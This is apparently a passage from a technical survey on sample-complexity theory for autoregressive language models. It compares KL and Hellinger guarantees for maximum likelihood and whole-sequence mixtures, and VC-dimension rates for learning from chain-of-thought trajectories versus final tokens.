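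Even with the uniform models, if no definition accepts more than κ answers to a question, then (ln|R| + ln(1/δ))/ε training questions are enough for the model to give some correct answer a probability of at least 1/κ on all but a fraction ε of questions. This guarantee helps if one can draw many answers and check them. For essays, though, κ grows exponentially with length, so the guaranteed probability shrinks exponentially.

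The objection is strongest when any correct answer is acceptable. Joshi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every answer to every question is correct. A learner then needs no data to earn full reward, but no learner can reproduce a demonstrator's arbitrary choices on questions it has not seen. In pre-training, by contrast, the goal is to match the distribution of text, so producing acceptable text is not enough. For fine-tuning, it is still unknown whether a transformer that judges answers is in practice easier to learn from demonstrations than one that writes answers.

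## KL divergence, long sequences and classes that miss the truth

The Hellinger theorem bounds the Hellinger distance between the trained model and the source, with no penalty for the sequence length H. But training minimises log loss, and the reducible part of that loss is the KL divergence, which can be large even when the Hellinger distance is small. The theorem also assumes that the model class contains the source, which nobody can check for text. The penalty for H returns if we measure error in KL divergence or drop this assumption, though for different reasons.

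### KL bounds for maximum likelihood

By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two distributions over sequences of length H is H times the average next-token divergence at a random position. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) uses this identity to turn any method for learning next-token distributions into one for learning distributions over whole sequences. The next-token method trains on one random position from each sequence. If its average KL divergence at such positions is at most ε/H, the divergence over whole sequences is at most ε.

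For maximum likelihood, a general upper bound follows from the Hellinger theorem once we limit how badly a model can underrate a token. Suppose every model in the class gives each token at least e^(−G) times its true probability. With G = 2.3, for example, no token gets less than a tenth of what it should. The shortfalls multiply over H tokens, so the true probability of a sequence is at most e^(GH) times its model probability. Write t for √(π(y)/P(y)). Then

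ln(P(y)/π(y)) = 2(1 − t) + 2(t − 1 − ln t).

Averaged over true sequences, the first term on the right is 2h². The second is at most (1 + GH)(1 − t)², because t never falls below e^(−GH/2), and the average of (1 − t)² is at most 2h². Together they give

KL(P‖π) ≤ (4 + 2GH) h²(P, π).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, the KL divergence of the maximum-likelihood model is at most (4 + 2GH) ln(|Π|/δ)/n. Here GH is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, and Chen and colleagues know of no general finite-sample bound that avoids this logarithm. For the class with one million 8-bit parameters and 555 million training sequences, the bound on h² was 0.01. With G = 2.3 and H = 1,000, the bound on KL is 46 nats per sequence, or 0.046 nats per token.

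For some classes, no proper learner can prevent the KL divergence from growing with H. A proper learner is one that always returns a member of the class, as maximum likelihood does. Chen and colleagues prove this for autoregressive linear models, in which the probability of each next token is proportional to exp(θ·φ), where φ is a fixed list of features of the context and the token, and θ holds the adjustable weights. For any H, they construct such a class with a single weight between −1 and 1. For every proper learner, there is a true distribution in this class for which the learner's KL divergence is at least H/(4n) with probability at least 25%.

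A small example shows how one weight can add so much to the KL divergence. Suppose that one prompt in n is informative. After it, the source produces H independent tokens, each of which is a 1 with probability e^θ/(e^θ + e^(−θ)), or 88% for θ = 1 and 12% for θ = −1. After any other prompt, the tokens do not depend on θ. There is a 37% chance that the n training sequences contain no informative prompt, and the learner then has to guess θ. If it guesses zero or less and the true value is 1, the KL divergence after an informative prompt is at least 0.328 nats per token. Informative prompts make up a share 1/n of the data, so the overall KL divergence is at least 0.328 H/n. But h² is at most 1/n for any H, because the model is wrong after only one prompt in n.

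More data solves this problem. If the frequency of informative prompts stays fixed while n grows, the learner eventually sees many of them, and longer sequences then help it estimate θ. Classical asymptotic theory gives a KL divergence of order d/n for a class with d parameters, with no factor of H. However, Chen and colleagues point out that this rate holds only beyond a minimum sample size, which typically grows with the logarithm of the largest ratio.

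They also trained small transformers to write out paths through graphs, a task whose true distribution they knew. The KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to path length. This fits the lower bound, but a constant error per token would produce the same pattern.

### Averaging models over whole sequences

An improper learner, which may return something outside the class, can avoid the factor H altogether. Doron-Arad and colleagues analyse one that treats each sequence as a single unit and averages the predictions of all the models:

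1. It starts with equal weights on all models in Π.
2. Before each training sequence yₜ, it forms the mixture mₜ, the weighted average of the models' distributions over whole sequences.
3. After seeing yₜ, it multiplies the weight of each model π by π(yₜ) and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
4. At the end it returns m̄, the plain average of the n mixtures.

Steps 2 and 3 are Bayesian updating from a uniform prior. The weight of a model before sequence t is proportional to its likelihood on the earlier sequences, so

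mₜ(yₜ) = Σ π(y₁)⋯π(yₜ) / Σ π(y₁)⋯π(yₜ₋₁),

where both sums run over the models in Π and the denominator for t = 1 is |Π|. When we multiply these fractions together, each numerator cancels the next denominator:

m₁(y₁) m₂(y₂) ⋯ mₙ(yₙ) = (1/|Π|) Σ π(y₁)⋯π(yₙ).

The sum on the right is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking negative logarithms shows that, for every training set, the total log loss of the successive mixtures exceeds that of any model in Π by at most ln|Π|.

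The learner builds mₜ before it sees yₜ, so each sequence is fresh data for the mixture that predicts it. The expected loss of mₜ on yₜ is therefore the entropy plus the expected KL(P‖mₜ), and there is no gap between training loss and true loss to control. Subtracting the entropy and dividing by n bounds the average divergence of the n mixtures. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence of their average m̄ is no larger:

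expected KL(P‖m̄) ≤ min KL(P‖π) + ln|Π|/n,

where the minimum is over the models in Π. Doron-Arad and colleagues add the uniform distribution to the candidates, to keep every loss finite, and so have |Π| + 1 in place of |Π|. They state the whole-sequence bound for well-specified classes, where the minimum is zero, but the argument does not need that assumption.

Neither H nor G appears in the bound. For the class with one million 8-bit parameters, the expected KL divergence with 555 million sequences is at most 0.01 nats per sequence, compared with 46 nats for maximum likelihood.

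The example with informative prompts shows how the mixture avoids the lower bound. Suppose the only candidates are θ = 1 and θ = −1, and training contained no informative prompt. The mixture then gives each candidate half the weight, so the probability it assigns to any sequence is at least half the true probability, and it loses at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats on an informative sequence of any length. A single guess on the wrong side loses at least 328 nats when H = 1,000. The mixture does better because it updates its weights after each token. If the first token is a 1, the weight on θ = 1 rises from 50% to 88%, and if the second is also a 1, it rises to 98%. No member of the class can adapt in this way, because the tokens are independent under each member.

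If θ can take any value between −1 and 1, a grid of about 2√H values is fine enough for the mixture. The mixture's loss on an informative sequence of 1,000 tokens is then at most 4.3 nats, and it grows like ln H instead of H.

This learner needs a lot of computation because, like the voting learner of Joshi and colleagues, it keeps a weight for every model. Its bound holds only on average over training sets. In the well-specified case, Markov's inequality turns it into a bound of 3 ln|Π|/n with probability at least two thirds. That step fails in the misspecified case because Markov's inequality needs a nonnegative quantity, and the excess can be negative, since the mixture can predict better than every model in the class.

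### When the class misses the truth

With a misspecified class, maximum likelihood can return a bad model even though the class contains a good one. Suppose that 1% of true sequences contain a certain rare token, once each, and that the class has two members. Model A gives this token zero probability but is otherwise exact, so it gives every sequence without the token 1/0.99 times its true probability. Model B makes every token equally likely at every position.

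The sum of √(P(y)A(y)) over all sequences is √0.99, so the squared Hellinger distance between A and the truth is 1 − √0.99, or about 0.005. For B, it is close to 1 on long sequences of structured text. But once the rare token appears in the training data, A has likelihood zero and maximum likelihood selects B. With 500 training sequences, this happens with probability 99.3%, and the probability rises with more data. A well-specified class rules out this outcome, because the true distribution never gives an observed sequence probability zero. For misspecified classes, Foster and colleagues add an error term to their bound, the smallest χ²-divergence of any model in the class. For a model π, this divergence is the average of P(y)/π(y) over sequences drawn from P, minus 1. It is infinite for A and, for long structured text, finite but very large for B, so the bound is vacuous here.

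A lower bound on the models' probabilities makes the failure milder but doesn't remove it. Suppose that 1% of documents are in French, the rest are in English, and each has 1,000 tokens. Model A is exact on English but gives each French token a tenth of its true probability. Its KL divergence is 1% of 1,000 × ln 10, or about 23 nats, and its h² is about 0.01. Model B is slightly wrong about every token, by 0.02 nats each, so its KL divergence is 20 nats. For small errors h² is about a quarter of the KL divergence, or 0.005 per token here, and over 1,000 tokens these errors combine to an h² of about 0.99. With enough data, maximum likelihood picks B because its KL divergence is lower, even though its h² is much higher.

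Longer documents make this worse. A rival model B is off by only 2 nats per document and has an h² of about 0.4. Model A loses to B once more than 0.09% of documents are French, even though A's h² at that point is about 450 times smaller than B's. For documents of 10,000 tokens, it is about 4,500 times smaller.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study guarantees of the form

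h²(P, π̂) ≤ C × min h²(P, π) + estimation error.

The approximation factor C measures how much worse the learned model can be than the best one in the class, even with unlimited data. For log loss, C has a proven upper bound of order GH/δ, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. The factor GH comes from cases like the French documents and is provably unavoidable, even as n goes to infinity.

The factor 1/δ arises because a smaller sample can happen to include a rare document that A predicts badly. Suppose only one document in 100,000 is French, and the rival B is again off by 2 nats per document. After 1,000 English documents, A is ahead by about 2,000 nats. A then loses 2,303 nats on a single French document, which puts B ahead. A sample of 1,000 training documents has a 1% chance of including a French one, and in that case maximum likelihood returns a model with an h² of 0.4 although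 the class contains one with an h² of 0.00001. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for log loss, either this dependence on δ or an extra factor of H in the estimation error is unavoidable.

They offer a remedy for each problem except the factor H. The first is to split the data into about 2 ln(2/δ) groups, train a separate model on each group in one half, and use the other half to choose among these models with a test more robust than likelihood. An unlucky document then spoils only one candidate, and the factor 1/δ disappears. The second applies to distillation, where a developer trains a small model on text from a large one and can look up the large model's probabilities. Mixing a tiny share of those probabilities into the small model during training replaces G with a logarithm of H and n.

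### What better estimators achieve and what they cost

The more robust test is the ρ-estimator of the statisticians Baraud and Birgé. It compares each model π with each rival π′ on every training sequence and assigns the score

(1 − √x)/(1 + √x), where x = π(y)/π′(y).

The score is positive if the rival fits the sequence better. It always lies between −1 and 1, whereas under log loss one sequence can outweigh all the others. The estimator picks the model with the lowest total score against its strongest rival. In the rare-token example, A scores close to −1 against B on 99% of sequences and +1 on the other 1%. Its total is about −0.98n, so the estimator picks A.

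Rohatgi and colleagues show that this estimator achieves a constant approximation factor that does not depend on H or G, with an estimation error of order ln(|Π|/δ)/n. The data therefore contain enough information to avoid the factor H. But the score applies to the probability ratio of a whole sequence and does not split into a sum over tokens. Finding the best model also requires searching over pairs of models, which is easy for a short list of candidates but impractical for a large network.

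Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in general, no cleverer per-token loss can do as well. They consider learners that choose a rule for each step in turn, with perfect knowledge of the true distribution up to that step but not beyond it. For some class with a separate rule per step, every such learner has an approximation factor of order H. However, the best model in that construction has an h² of only 2^(−H). For 20 tokens, this is about one in a million, so even 20 times as much is harmless. The result therefore rules out a constant-factor guarantee for per-token methods, but it does not show that their error is ever large. The example of the French documents is stronger evidence of practical harm, although it concerns only log loss.

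Methods that abandon per-token losses face a computational limit. Standard training of autoregressive linear models is efficient because log loss is convex in the weights. But Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm for these models can reduce the approximation factor to about e^√(ln H), which grows more slowly than any power of H. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is hard, an assumption also used in cryptography. The problem is to find a hidden subset of bits from examples labelled by whether the subset contains an odd number of ones, when some labels are wrong. The result also covers improper learners, but it leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve a factor such as √H.

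For two-token vocabularies, Rohatgi and colleagues reduce the approximation factor by using more computation. They cut the sequence into blocks of K tokens and learn each block with a relaxed version of the ρ-estimator. Each block has a constant approximation factor, and the H/K blocks together have a factor of order H/K. The running time is polynomial for fixed K but grows exponentially as K increases. With K = H^(1/3), the factor is of order H^(2/3) and the running time is roughly exponential in H^(2/3).

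### Measuring the same failure in KL divergence

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, measure both the learned model and the best model in the class by KL divergence, and the approximation factor stops growing with H. Let Π₀ be the set of candidate rules for a single step, and suppose that the model applies one shared rule from Π₀ at every step. For any ε > 0, their bound for maximum likelihood is, up to constants in the last term,

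KL(P‖π̂) ≤ (1 + ε) min KL(P‖π) + ((1 + ε)²/ε) × (GH + 1) ln(|Π₀|/δ)/n.

If the model has a separate rule for each step, ln(|Π₀|/δ) becomes ln(H|Π₀|/δ). A smaller ε brings the approximation factor closer to 1 but raises the estimation error. The multipliers on the approximation and estimation terms are 2 and 4 at ε = 1, and 1.1 and 12.1 at ε = 0.1.

The approximation factor stays constant because log loss estimates KL divergence directly, up to the entropy, and KL adds up exactly over tokens. Squared Hellinger distance (h²) doesn't add up this way. In the French example, each French token has an h² of 0.68 given its context, which sums to 684 over a French document. Only 1% of documents are French, so the average sum per document is 6.8, but the h² for whole documents is only 0.01. An analysis that bounds the error for each token and then adds up the bounds can therefore lose a factor of order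 H.

The rate is 1/n, instead of the 1/√n from Hoeffding's inequality, because the log ratio ln(P/π) has a small variance whenever its average is small. This makes the loss of a nearly correct model easy to estimate. The proof by Xu and colleagues works one step at a time, which removes a factor of H when each step has its own rule. A whole-sequence argument would give two factors of H, one from the size of the class, since ln|Π| = H ln|Π₀|, and one from the range of the loss. At a single step the log ratio is at most G and the class has |Π₀| members, so adding up H steps gives only one factor of H and a logarithm.

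The ε cannot be zero for a proper learner that has to succeed with high probability. Xu and colleagues use a coin whose probability of heads is either ½ + b or ½ − b, where b = 1/(10√n), and a class containing only the probabilities ¾ and ¼. No learner can reliably tell from n tosses which way the coin is biased, so a proper learner picks the wrong model at least a third of the time for one of the two coins. The wrong choice increases the KL divergence by 2b ln 3, or 0.22/√n nats. With 10,000 tosses this is 0.0022 nats, far more than 1/n. If each sequence repeats its first toss H times, the excess is H times as large. The excess is still small compared with the approximation error, which is 0.14 nats for a single toss, so multiplying the approximation error by a factor slightly above 1 is enough to cover it. An improper learner that averages the two models would predict ½ and do much better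 than either.

### Does the error from finite data have to grow with length?

Xu and colleagues conclude that the factor H in the estimation error is intrinsic to learning in KL divergence, for both shared and separate rules. The mixture bound of ln|Π|/n has no such factor. The two results seem incompatible because the lower bound of Xu and colleagues reads as a constant times HG² ln|Π|/n. That bound applies to learners that select a member of the class, for any H and any G up to 1.

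In the proof, however, the logarithm is that of |Π₀|, the number of rules for one step. At each step the true next-token distribution is one of |Π₀| nearly uniform distributions, and the choice at one step carries no information about the others. The distributions are so close together that, by Fano's inequality, any learner gets each step wrong at least half the time. Each mistake costs at least G² ln|Π₀|/(32n), so the expected total is at least

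HG² ln|Π₀|/(64n).

The class has |Π₀|^H members, so ln|Π| = H ln|Π₀| and the lower bound equals G² ln|Π|/(64n), with no further factor of H. The mixture bound is H ln|Π₀|/n, which is at least 64 times as large. With 1,000 steps, 16 rules per step, G = 1 and a million sequences, the lower bound is 0.00004 nats and the mixture bound is 0.003 nats. Both grow with H because each extra step adds another unknown rule. Reconciling them does not require the restriction to proper learners.

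With one shared rule the number of unknowns stays fixed, and the argument of Xu and colleagues does not show that the error from finite data grows with H. They reason that under misspecification the truth may still have a different rule at each step, and that restricting the learner to a shared rule cannot reduce its error. The total KL divergence is indeed at least as large as before, but a shared rule cannot match a truth that changes from step to step, so the lower bound may consist entirely of approximation error.

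The conclusion is nonetheless correct for proper learners, because the one-weight class of Chen and colleagues shares its weight across all steps and still forces a KL divergence of H/(4n). It is false for improper learners, because the mixture bound for a shared rule is ln|Π₀|/n, which has no factor of H. Xu and colleagues analyse a Bayesian learner that averages models, but it averages next-token probabilities separately at each step, with weights fixed after training. In the example with informative prompts, such a learner keeps predicting 50% for every token and loses 0.328 nats each time. The weights have to keep changing within the sequence to avoid the factor H.

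| Error from finite data, in KL divergence | One shared rule | Separate rule per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum likelihood, upper bound | GH ln\|Π₀\| / n | GH ln(H\|Π₀\|) / n |
| Any proper learner, lower bound for some class | H / 4n | G²H ln\|Π₀\| / 64n |
| Average of whole-sequence mixtures, upper bound | ln\|Π₀\| / n | H ln\|Π₀\| / n |

The first row omits constants and the dependence on δ.

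Xu and colleagues also state a lower bound of order H²G² ln|Π|/n for proper learners when the rules at different steps depend on one another, and they use it to argue for fitting each step separately. Their proof requires H²G²/32 to be below one half, so it works only if GH is less than about 4, which means fewer than 40 tokens when G = 0.1. The bound cannot hold for much longer sequences, because maximum likelihood is a proper learner and its KL divergence in a well-specified class is at most of order GH ln|Π|/n.

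### Is growth with length an artefact of the distance?

Xu and colleagues call the factor H in the Hellinger results a "metric-induced artifact". They argue that KL divergence is the natural measure because it matches the training objective. They would also rather have H in the estimation error, which more data can reduce, than in the approximation factor, which data cannot change. A small KL divergence also limits how far the model's expected reward can fall below the source's. By Pinsker's inequality, the shortfall is at most √(KL/2) if the reward for a text lies between 0 and 1.

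The argument for Hellinger distance uses the same kind of reward. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that the largest shortfall in expected reward, over all such rewards, equals the total variation distance, which Hellinger distance bounds from above and below. In the French example, model A writes documents that match the source except for the 1% in French, while almost every document from model B differs detectably from real text. Maximum likelihood still returns B when the result is measured in KL divergence.

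B is the better model for compressing text, and A is better for generating it. Log loss is the length of a text after ideal compression, and on average A uses 33 bits more than necessary per document, while B uses 29 more. The growth of the approximation factor is an artefact only for compression.

For the second purpose, the constant factor in KL divergence is less useful than it seems, because it multiplies the divergence of the best model in the class, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge typically grows with the sequence length H. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound once that divergence reaches 2 nats per sequence, which is 0.002 nats per token for a sequence of 1,000 tokens. For model B, the bound on the shortfall in reward is √10, but the shortfall can never exceed 1.

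Hellinger distance has a similar weakness on long texts. If the best model in the class is off by 0.02 nats at every token, its h² over 1,000 tokens is 0.99, so even an approximation factor of 1 guarantees almost nothing. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt whether this way of measuring misspecification is meaningful for pre-training, and they ask for notions that still give useful guarantees when every model in the class is far from the truth. The KL bound is still informative in that case, but only about loss. It guarantees that, with enough data, the trained model's excess loss is close to the lowest that any model in the class can achieve.

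## VC dimension and next-token rules applied many times over

The bounds so far measure the size of a class by ln|Π| or by a covering number. VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which a class can produce every pattern of answers, can be far smaller, but it applies only to yes-or-no rules. A next-token rule over a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, is such a rule if it always picks the same token after the same text. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, used this to carry VC theory over to generation. (This is a separate paper from the one on correct demonstrations.)

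### Three kinds of training data

A next-token rule takes a prompt, outputs one token and appends it to the text. It then does the same with the longer text, until it has generated H tokens. The last token is the answer, and the other generated tokens are intermediate steps. For example, suppose the rule outputs 1 if exactly one of the last two tokens is a 1, and 0 otherwise. With H = 4, it generates 1, 0, 1, 1 from the prompt 01, so its answer is 1.

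A learner can train on three kinds of data:

- Single steps: a text and the token that follows it.
- Whole trajectories: a prompt and all H generated tokens, here 01 and 1011. The literature calls this chain-of-thought supervision.
- Final tokens: a prompt and its answer, with the intermediate steps hidden. The literature calls this end-to-end supervision.

The class contains the true rule, and the prompts come independently from one distribution. The error of a learned rule is the probability that it gives a wrong answer to a new prompt.

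A deterministic rule gives a trajectory probability 1 if it reproduces every token and probability 0 otherwise. The likelihood of n trajectories is the product of these probabilities, so a single wrong token makes it zero. Since the true rule has likelihood 1, maximum likelihood means choosing any rule that is consistent with every trajectory, and all such rules are tied.

Here, squared Hellinger distance equals the probability that two rules generate different trajectories from a random prompt. The Hellinger theorem therefore bounds the probability that the learned rule generates any wrong token by ln(|Π|/δ)/n. A class of |Π| rules produces at most |Π| different mappings from prompts to final tokens, so the same bound holds for a learner that sees only final tokens. For finite classes, the guarantee does not depend on the trajectory length H or on whether the learner sees the intermediate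 steps.

Joshi and colleagues apply this to computer programs by building a class of next-token rules that imitates Turing machines step by step. At each step, a machine with S internal states reads one of three symbols, then writes one of two symbols, makes one of three moves and enters its next state, so there are (6S)^(3S) such machines. For S = 100, the natural logarithm of this number is 1,919, and about 192,000 examples are enough for an error of 1% at 95% confidence, whether each run takes a thousand steps or a billion. A learner that sees the trajectories can also find a consistent rule quickly, because each step of a run shows one entry of the machine's transition table, but nobody knows a feasible method for learning from the answers alone.

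### How length enters for infinite classes

Suppose the class is infinite but has VC dimension k. Whether a rule reproduces n training trajectories depends only on its predictions on the nH texts that occur along them. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the class produces at most (enH/k)ᵏ patterns of predictions on these texts. The logarithm of this bound is k ln(enH/k), which grows only logarithmically with the trajectory length H. Joshi and colleagues conclude that any consistent rule has error at most ε after on the order of k ln(H) ln(1/ε)/ε trajectories, plus a term for confidence.

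A learner that sees only final tokens does not know which intermediate texts the true rule produced. Each prompt has up to 2ᴴ continuations, so the count of patterns has to cover n2ᴴ texts, and the base-2 logarithm of the resulting bound is roughly kH. For k = 100, H = 1,000 and 10,000 prompts, the bound on the number of patterns is e^1,251 with trajectories and e^69,875 with final tokens. The final-token bound exceeds 2^10,000, or e^6,931, the number of possible ways to answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions, so it does not rule out any pattern.

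Joshi and colleagues proved that this linear growth is unavoidable for some classes. For every k and H, there is a class of VC dimension k such that any learner trained on fewer than kH/2 final tokens has, for some rule in the class, an error of at least 25% with probability at least 80%.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives a simple class with the same growth for k = 1. Each rule has a secret infinite string of bits. If the text so far is the beginning of that string, the rule outputs the next secret bit, and otherwise it outputs 0. The class has VC dimension 1 because no two texts can receive all four patterns of outputs. If neither text continues the other, no rule outputs 1 on both. If one continues the other, a rule that outputs 1 on the longer text must have a secret string that begins with that text, and this fixes the rule's output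 on the shorter one.

If the secret string starts with H zeros and we apply the rule H times to a prompt of j zeros, for each j from 1 to H, the final answer is bit j + H of the string. These bits are at different positions and can take any combination of values, so the final answers have VC dimension H.

Suppose H is 1,000, all thousand prompts are equally common, and the secret bits after the zeros are coin tosses. A hundred final tokens reveal at most a hundred answers, leaving an average error of at least 45%. A trajectory from a prompt of j zeros also reveals the answers to all shorter prompts. Among a hundred random prompts, the longest has about 990 zeros, so a hundred trajectories leave about 1% of prompts unanswered and an average error of about 0.5%.

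### Growth rates between constant and linear

Joshi and colleagues showed that the sample size for final tokens grows at most like ln H, rather than linearly, if the class has finite Littlestone dimension. This is defined like VC dimension, except that each question may depend on the earlier answers. The secret strings have infinite Littlestone dimension, since one can ask for the next bit after every answer. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) shows that logarithmic growth does occur, by drawing a class at random and proving that the VC dimension of its final answers grows at least in proportion to ln H.

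Joshi and colleagues asked whether growth rates between logarithmic and linear are possible. Hanneke and colleagues found that almost all of them are. For every non-decreasing growth rate r with r(a + b) ≤ r(a) + r(b), they proved that there is a class whose final answers have a VC dimension between r(H) and 2r(H).

The construction restricts where the secret strings may contain ones. If ones can occur only at positions 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on (one more than each square), or at these positions all shifted by the same amount, the VC dimension of the final answers is the largest number of allowed positions among any H consecutive positions. This number is √H rounded up, which is 10 for H = 100 and 100 for H = 10,000. If the gaps between allowed positions are wider, the VC dimension grows more slowly with H.

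Consequently, no single number assigned to a class can characterise sublinear growth the way VC dimension characterises learnability. Suppose some number were finite exactly when growth is sublinear, and each finite value implied a sublinear upper bound. These bounds form a list, and one can construct a sublinear rate that eventually exceeds every bound on it. Some class grows at that rate. Its number would have to be finite, say 7, yet its growth would exceed the bound for 7. However, Hanneke and colleagues give a condition for logarithmic growth that is weaker than finite Littlestone dimension. It limits how richly the possible continuations of any one prompt can branch.

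### Removing the length with full trajectories

For trajectories, Hanneke and colleagues removed the factor ln H. Their proof uses sample compression. Suppose a learner's rule fits all n training examples and can be reconstructed from s of them. The other n − s examples then serve as a test that the rule passed. There are at most nˢ ways to pick the s examples, so a union bound gives an error of order s ln(n)/n. If each example is a whole trajectory, H does not appear in this bound.

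To find such a rule, they cut every trajectory into single-step examples and apply a method of Moran and Yehudayoff, which fits several rules to small subsets and combines their predictions by vote. Each of these rules is fitted to steps from only a few trajectories, which are enough to reconstruct it. The drawback is an extra factor k*, the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of rules and inputs exchanged. It is close to k for linear rules but can be exponentially larger in general.

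The result requires a finite VC dimension. Hanneke and colleagues prove that without one, the learnability of the final token can depend on whether H is odd or even. For example, suppose each rule stores an arbitrary yes-or-no answer to each of infinitely many questions. After a question, it outputs the stored answer, then 0, then the answer again, copied from the text, then 0, and so on. When H is even, the final token is always 0, so there is nothing to learn. When H is odd, the final token is the stored answer, and a learner cannot infer the answers to questions it has not seen, however many trajectories it is given.

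### Voting among consistent rules

Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, reached the best possible rate for trajectories, which is of order

(k + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Learning a single step already requires this much data, so long trajectories are no harder to learn than single tokens. Li's learner is impractical because for every new prompt it must build a graph of all the trajectories that the class can generate on that prompt and the training prompts.

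Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, obtain the same rate with bagging, a method from the 1990s that trains several models on resampled data and lets them vote:

1. Pick a number j at random between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw j trajectories, with repetition allowed, from the first j in the training set.
3. Find a rule in the class that reproduces all of them.
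4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are log₂(2H/δ) rules, rounded up (and at least four).
5. To answer a prompt, let the rules vote on the next token, append the winner and vote again on the longer text.

For H = 1,000 and 95% confidence, this takes 16 rules.

The vote is needed because a single consistent rule can do worse. Li proved that for some class and some way of choosing among tied rules, the expected error is at least of order k ln(H)/n. Maximum likelihood is therefore not optimal here when ties are broken badly, even though the class contains the true rule.

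A vote helps because different rules go wrong at different steps. Suppose that on some prompt each consistent rule has a 0.1% chance of error at each of 1,000 steps, and that all errors are independent. One rule then gets the whole trajectory right only 37% of the time. The vote fails only if at least 8 of the 16 rules are wrong at the same step, which almost never happens.

The proof shows that most prompts resemble this one. For each prompt, it picks the step at which a rule trained on a random sample is most likely to err. This choice does not depend on the actual training set, so it turns every trajectory into one ordinary single-step example. A consistent rule makes no training errors on these examples, so classical theory limits its chance of error on new ones with no factor of H. The square of the chance of error at the chosen step, averaged over prompts, is at most a constant times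 k/n. Therefore, on most prompts, the great majority of consistent rules are right at every step.

The learner has only one training set, so it resamples that set instead of drawing fresh data. A resample leaves out any given trajectory with a probability of at least 37%, and the left-out trajectory is a fair test of a predictor trained on that resample. Each extra voter halves the bound on the chance that the vote fails at a given step, so about log₂ H voters are enough to cover H steps.

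The bound of Altabaa and colleagues on the chance of any wrong token is at least 36,000 × (k + ln(4/δ))/n, so for k = 100 and 95% confidence it is vacuous below 3.8 million trajectories. For vocabularies of more than two tokens, the rate is optimal up to a logarithmic factor in the vocabulary size.

Running 16 models takes 16 times as much compute per generated token. Altabaa and colleagues avoid this by distillation. The ensemble generates trajectories for about n ln(nH) new prompts, and the learner picks the single rule that disagrees with the fewest of these trajectories. For n = 10,000 and H = 1,000, that is about 161,000 prompts, none of which needs a human demonstration. The single rule keeps the same rate, so the factor ln H applies to the number of unlabelled prompts instead of the number of demonstrations.

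The table compares the rates for k = 100, H = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, without constants or the terms for confidence.

| Training data and learner | Rate | Number of examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single steps, judged on one token | k/ε | 10,000 |
| Trajectories, any consistent rule | k ln(H) ln(1/ε)/ε | 318,000 |
| Trajectories, compression | k k* ln(k k*) ln(1/ε)/ε | 42 million if k* = 100 |
| Trajectories, bagging | k/ε | 10,000 |
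| Final tokens, worst class | kH/ε | 10 million |

The compression bound was the first that holds for every class of finite VC dimension and does not depend on H, but with k* = 100 it improves on the bound for consistent rules only when H exceeds e^921. Bagging needs ten thousand trajectories, which contain ten million generated tokens. A learner that sees only the final token for each prompt needs the same number of tokens, but a thousand times more prompts.

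### Linear thresholds

These rates are for the worst class of a given VC dimension. One concrete class consists of rules that output 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits reaches a threshold. Its VC dimension for a single step is about d, and learning from trajectories takes on the order of d/ε examples. There are at most about 2^(d²) such rules on d bits, so learning from final tokens takes at most on the order of d²/ε examples, however large H is. Joshi and colleagues did not know whether this d² could be reduced to d.

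Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions*, proved that the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to d² once H is at least d². They arrange arbitrary yes-or-no labels in a square table, read each row as a binary number and store these numbers in the weights. The prompt names a row and a position in that row. The rule then recovers the row's digits one at a time, from left to right. For 13, which is 1101 in binary, it finds that 13 is at least 8, that the remaining 5 is at least 4, that the remaining 1 is less than 2, and that 1 is at least 1. The number of rows can be proportional to d, so the number of labels can be proportional to d². The proven lower bound on the VC dimension is d²/3024², which exceeds d only when d is above 9.1 million. The result settles how the sample size grows but gives little guidance for smaller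 models.

The computational gap is wider. With trajectories, finding a consistent rule means solving a system of linear inequalities, which linear programming does efficiently. With final tokens, Joshi and colleagues proved that no learner can succeed in polynomial time under standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the hardness of inverting RSA encryption. A single threshold rule, applied repeatedly, can simulate a circuit with several layers of gates. The intermediate tokens are the outputs of the hidden gates, and without them the learner must infer the circuit from its inputs and outputs alone.

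### Random rules

Ordinary text has no single correct next token. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, the source of the mixture bound for finite classes, Doron-Arad and colleagues study rules that give a probability for the next token. The learner must estimate the probability that the final token is 1, and the error is the KL divergence from the true probability.

Randomness undermines the deterministic results in two ways. First, a deterministic trajectory reveals the exact answer at every text it passes through, whereas a random one reveals only one sample from the next-token distribution at each step. Second, a deterministic rule is either right or wrong after a given text, but learned probabilities are usually slightly wrong after every text, and generation can magnify these small errors.

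Suppose a rule tosses 101 coins, each with a 51% chance of a 1, and then outputs the majority. A learner that treats every coin as fair has an error of 0.0002 nats per toss. But the majority is 1 with probability 58%, so the learner's error on the final token is 0.013 nats, 64 times as large. If the required accuracy is 0.001 nats, the learner can predict single tosses without any data about the coins, but it needs data to predict the final token. If the direction of the bias is set separately for each prompt, the amount of data needed grows with the number of prompts.

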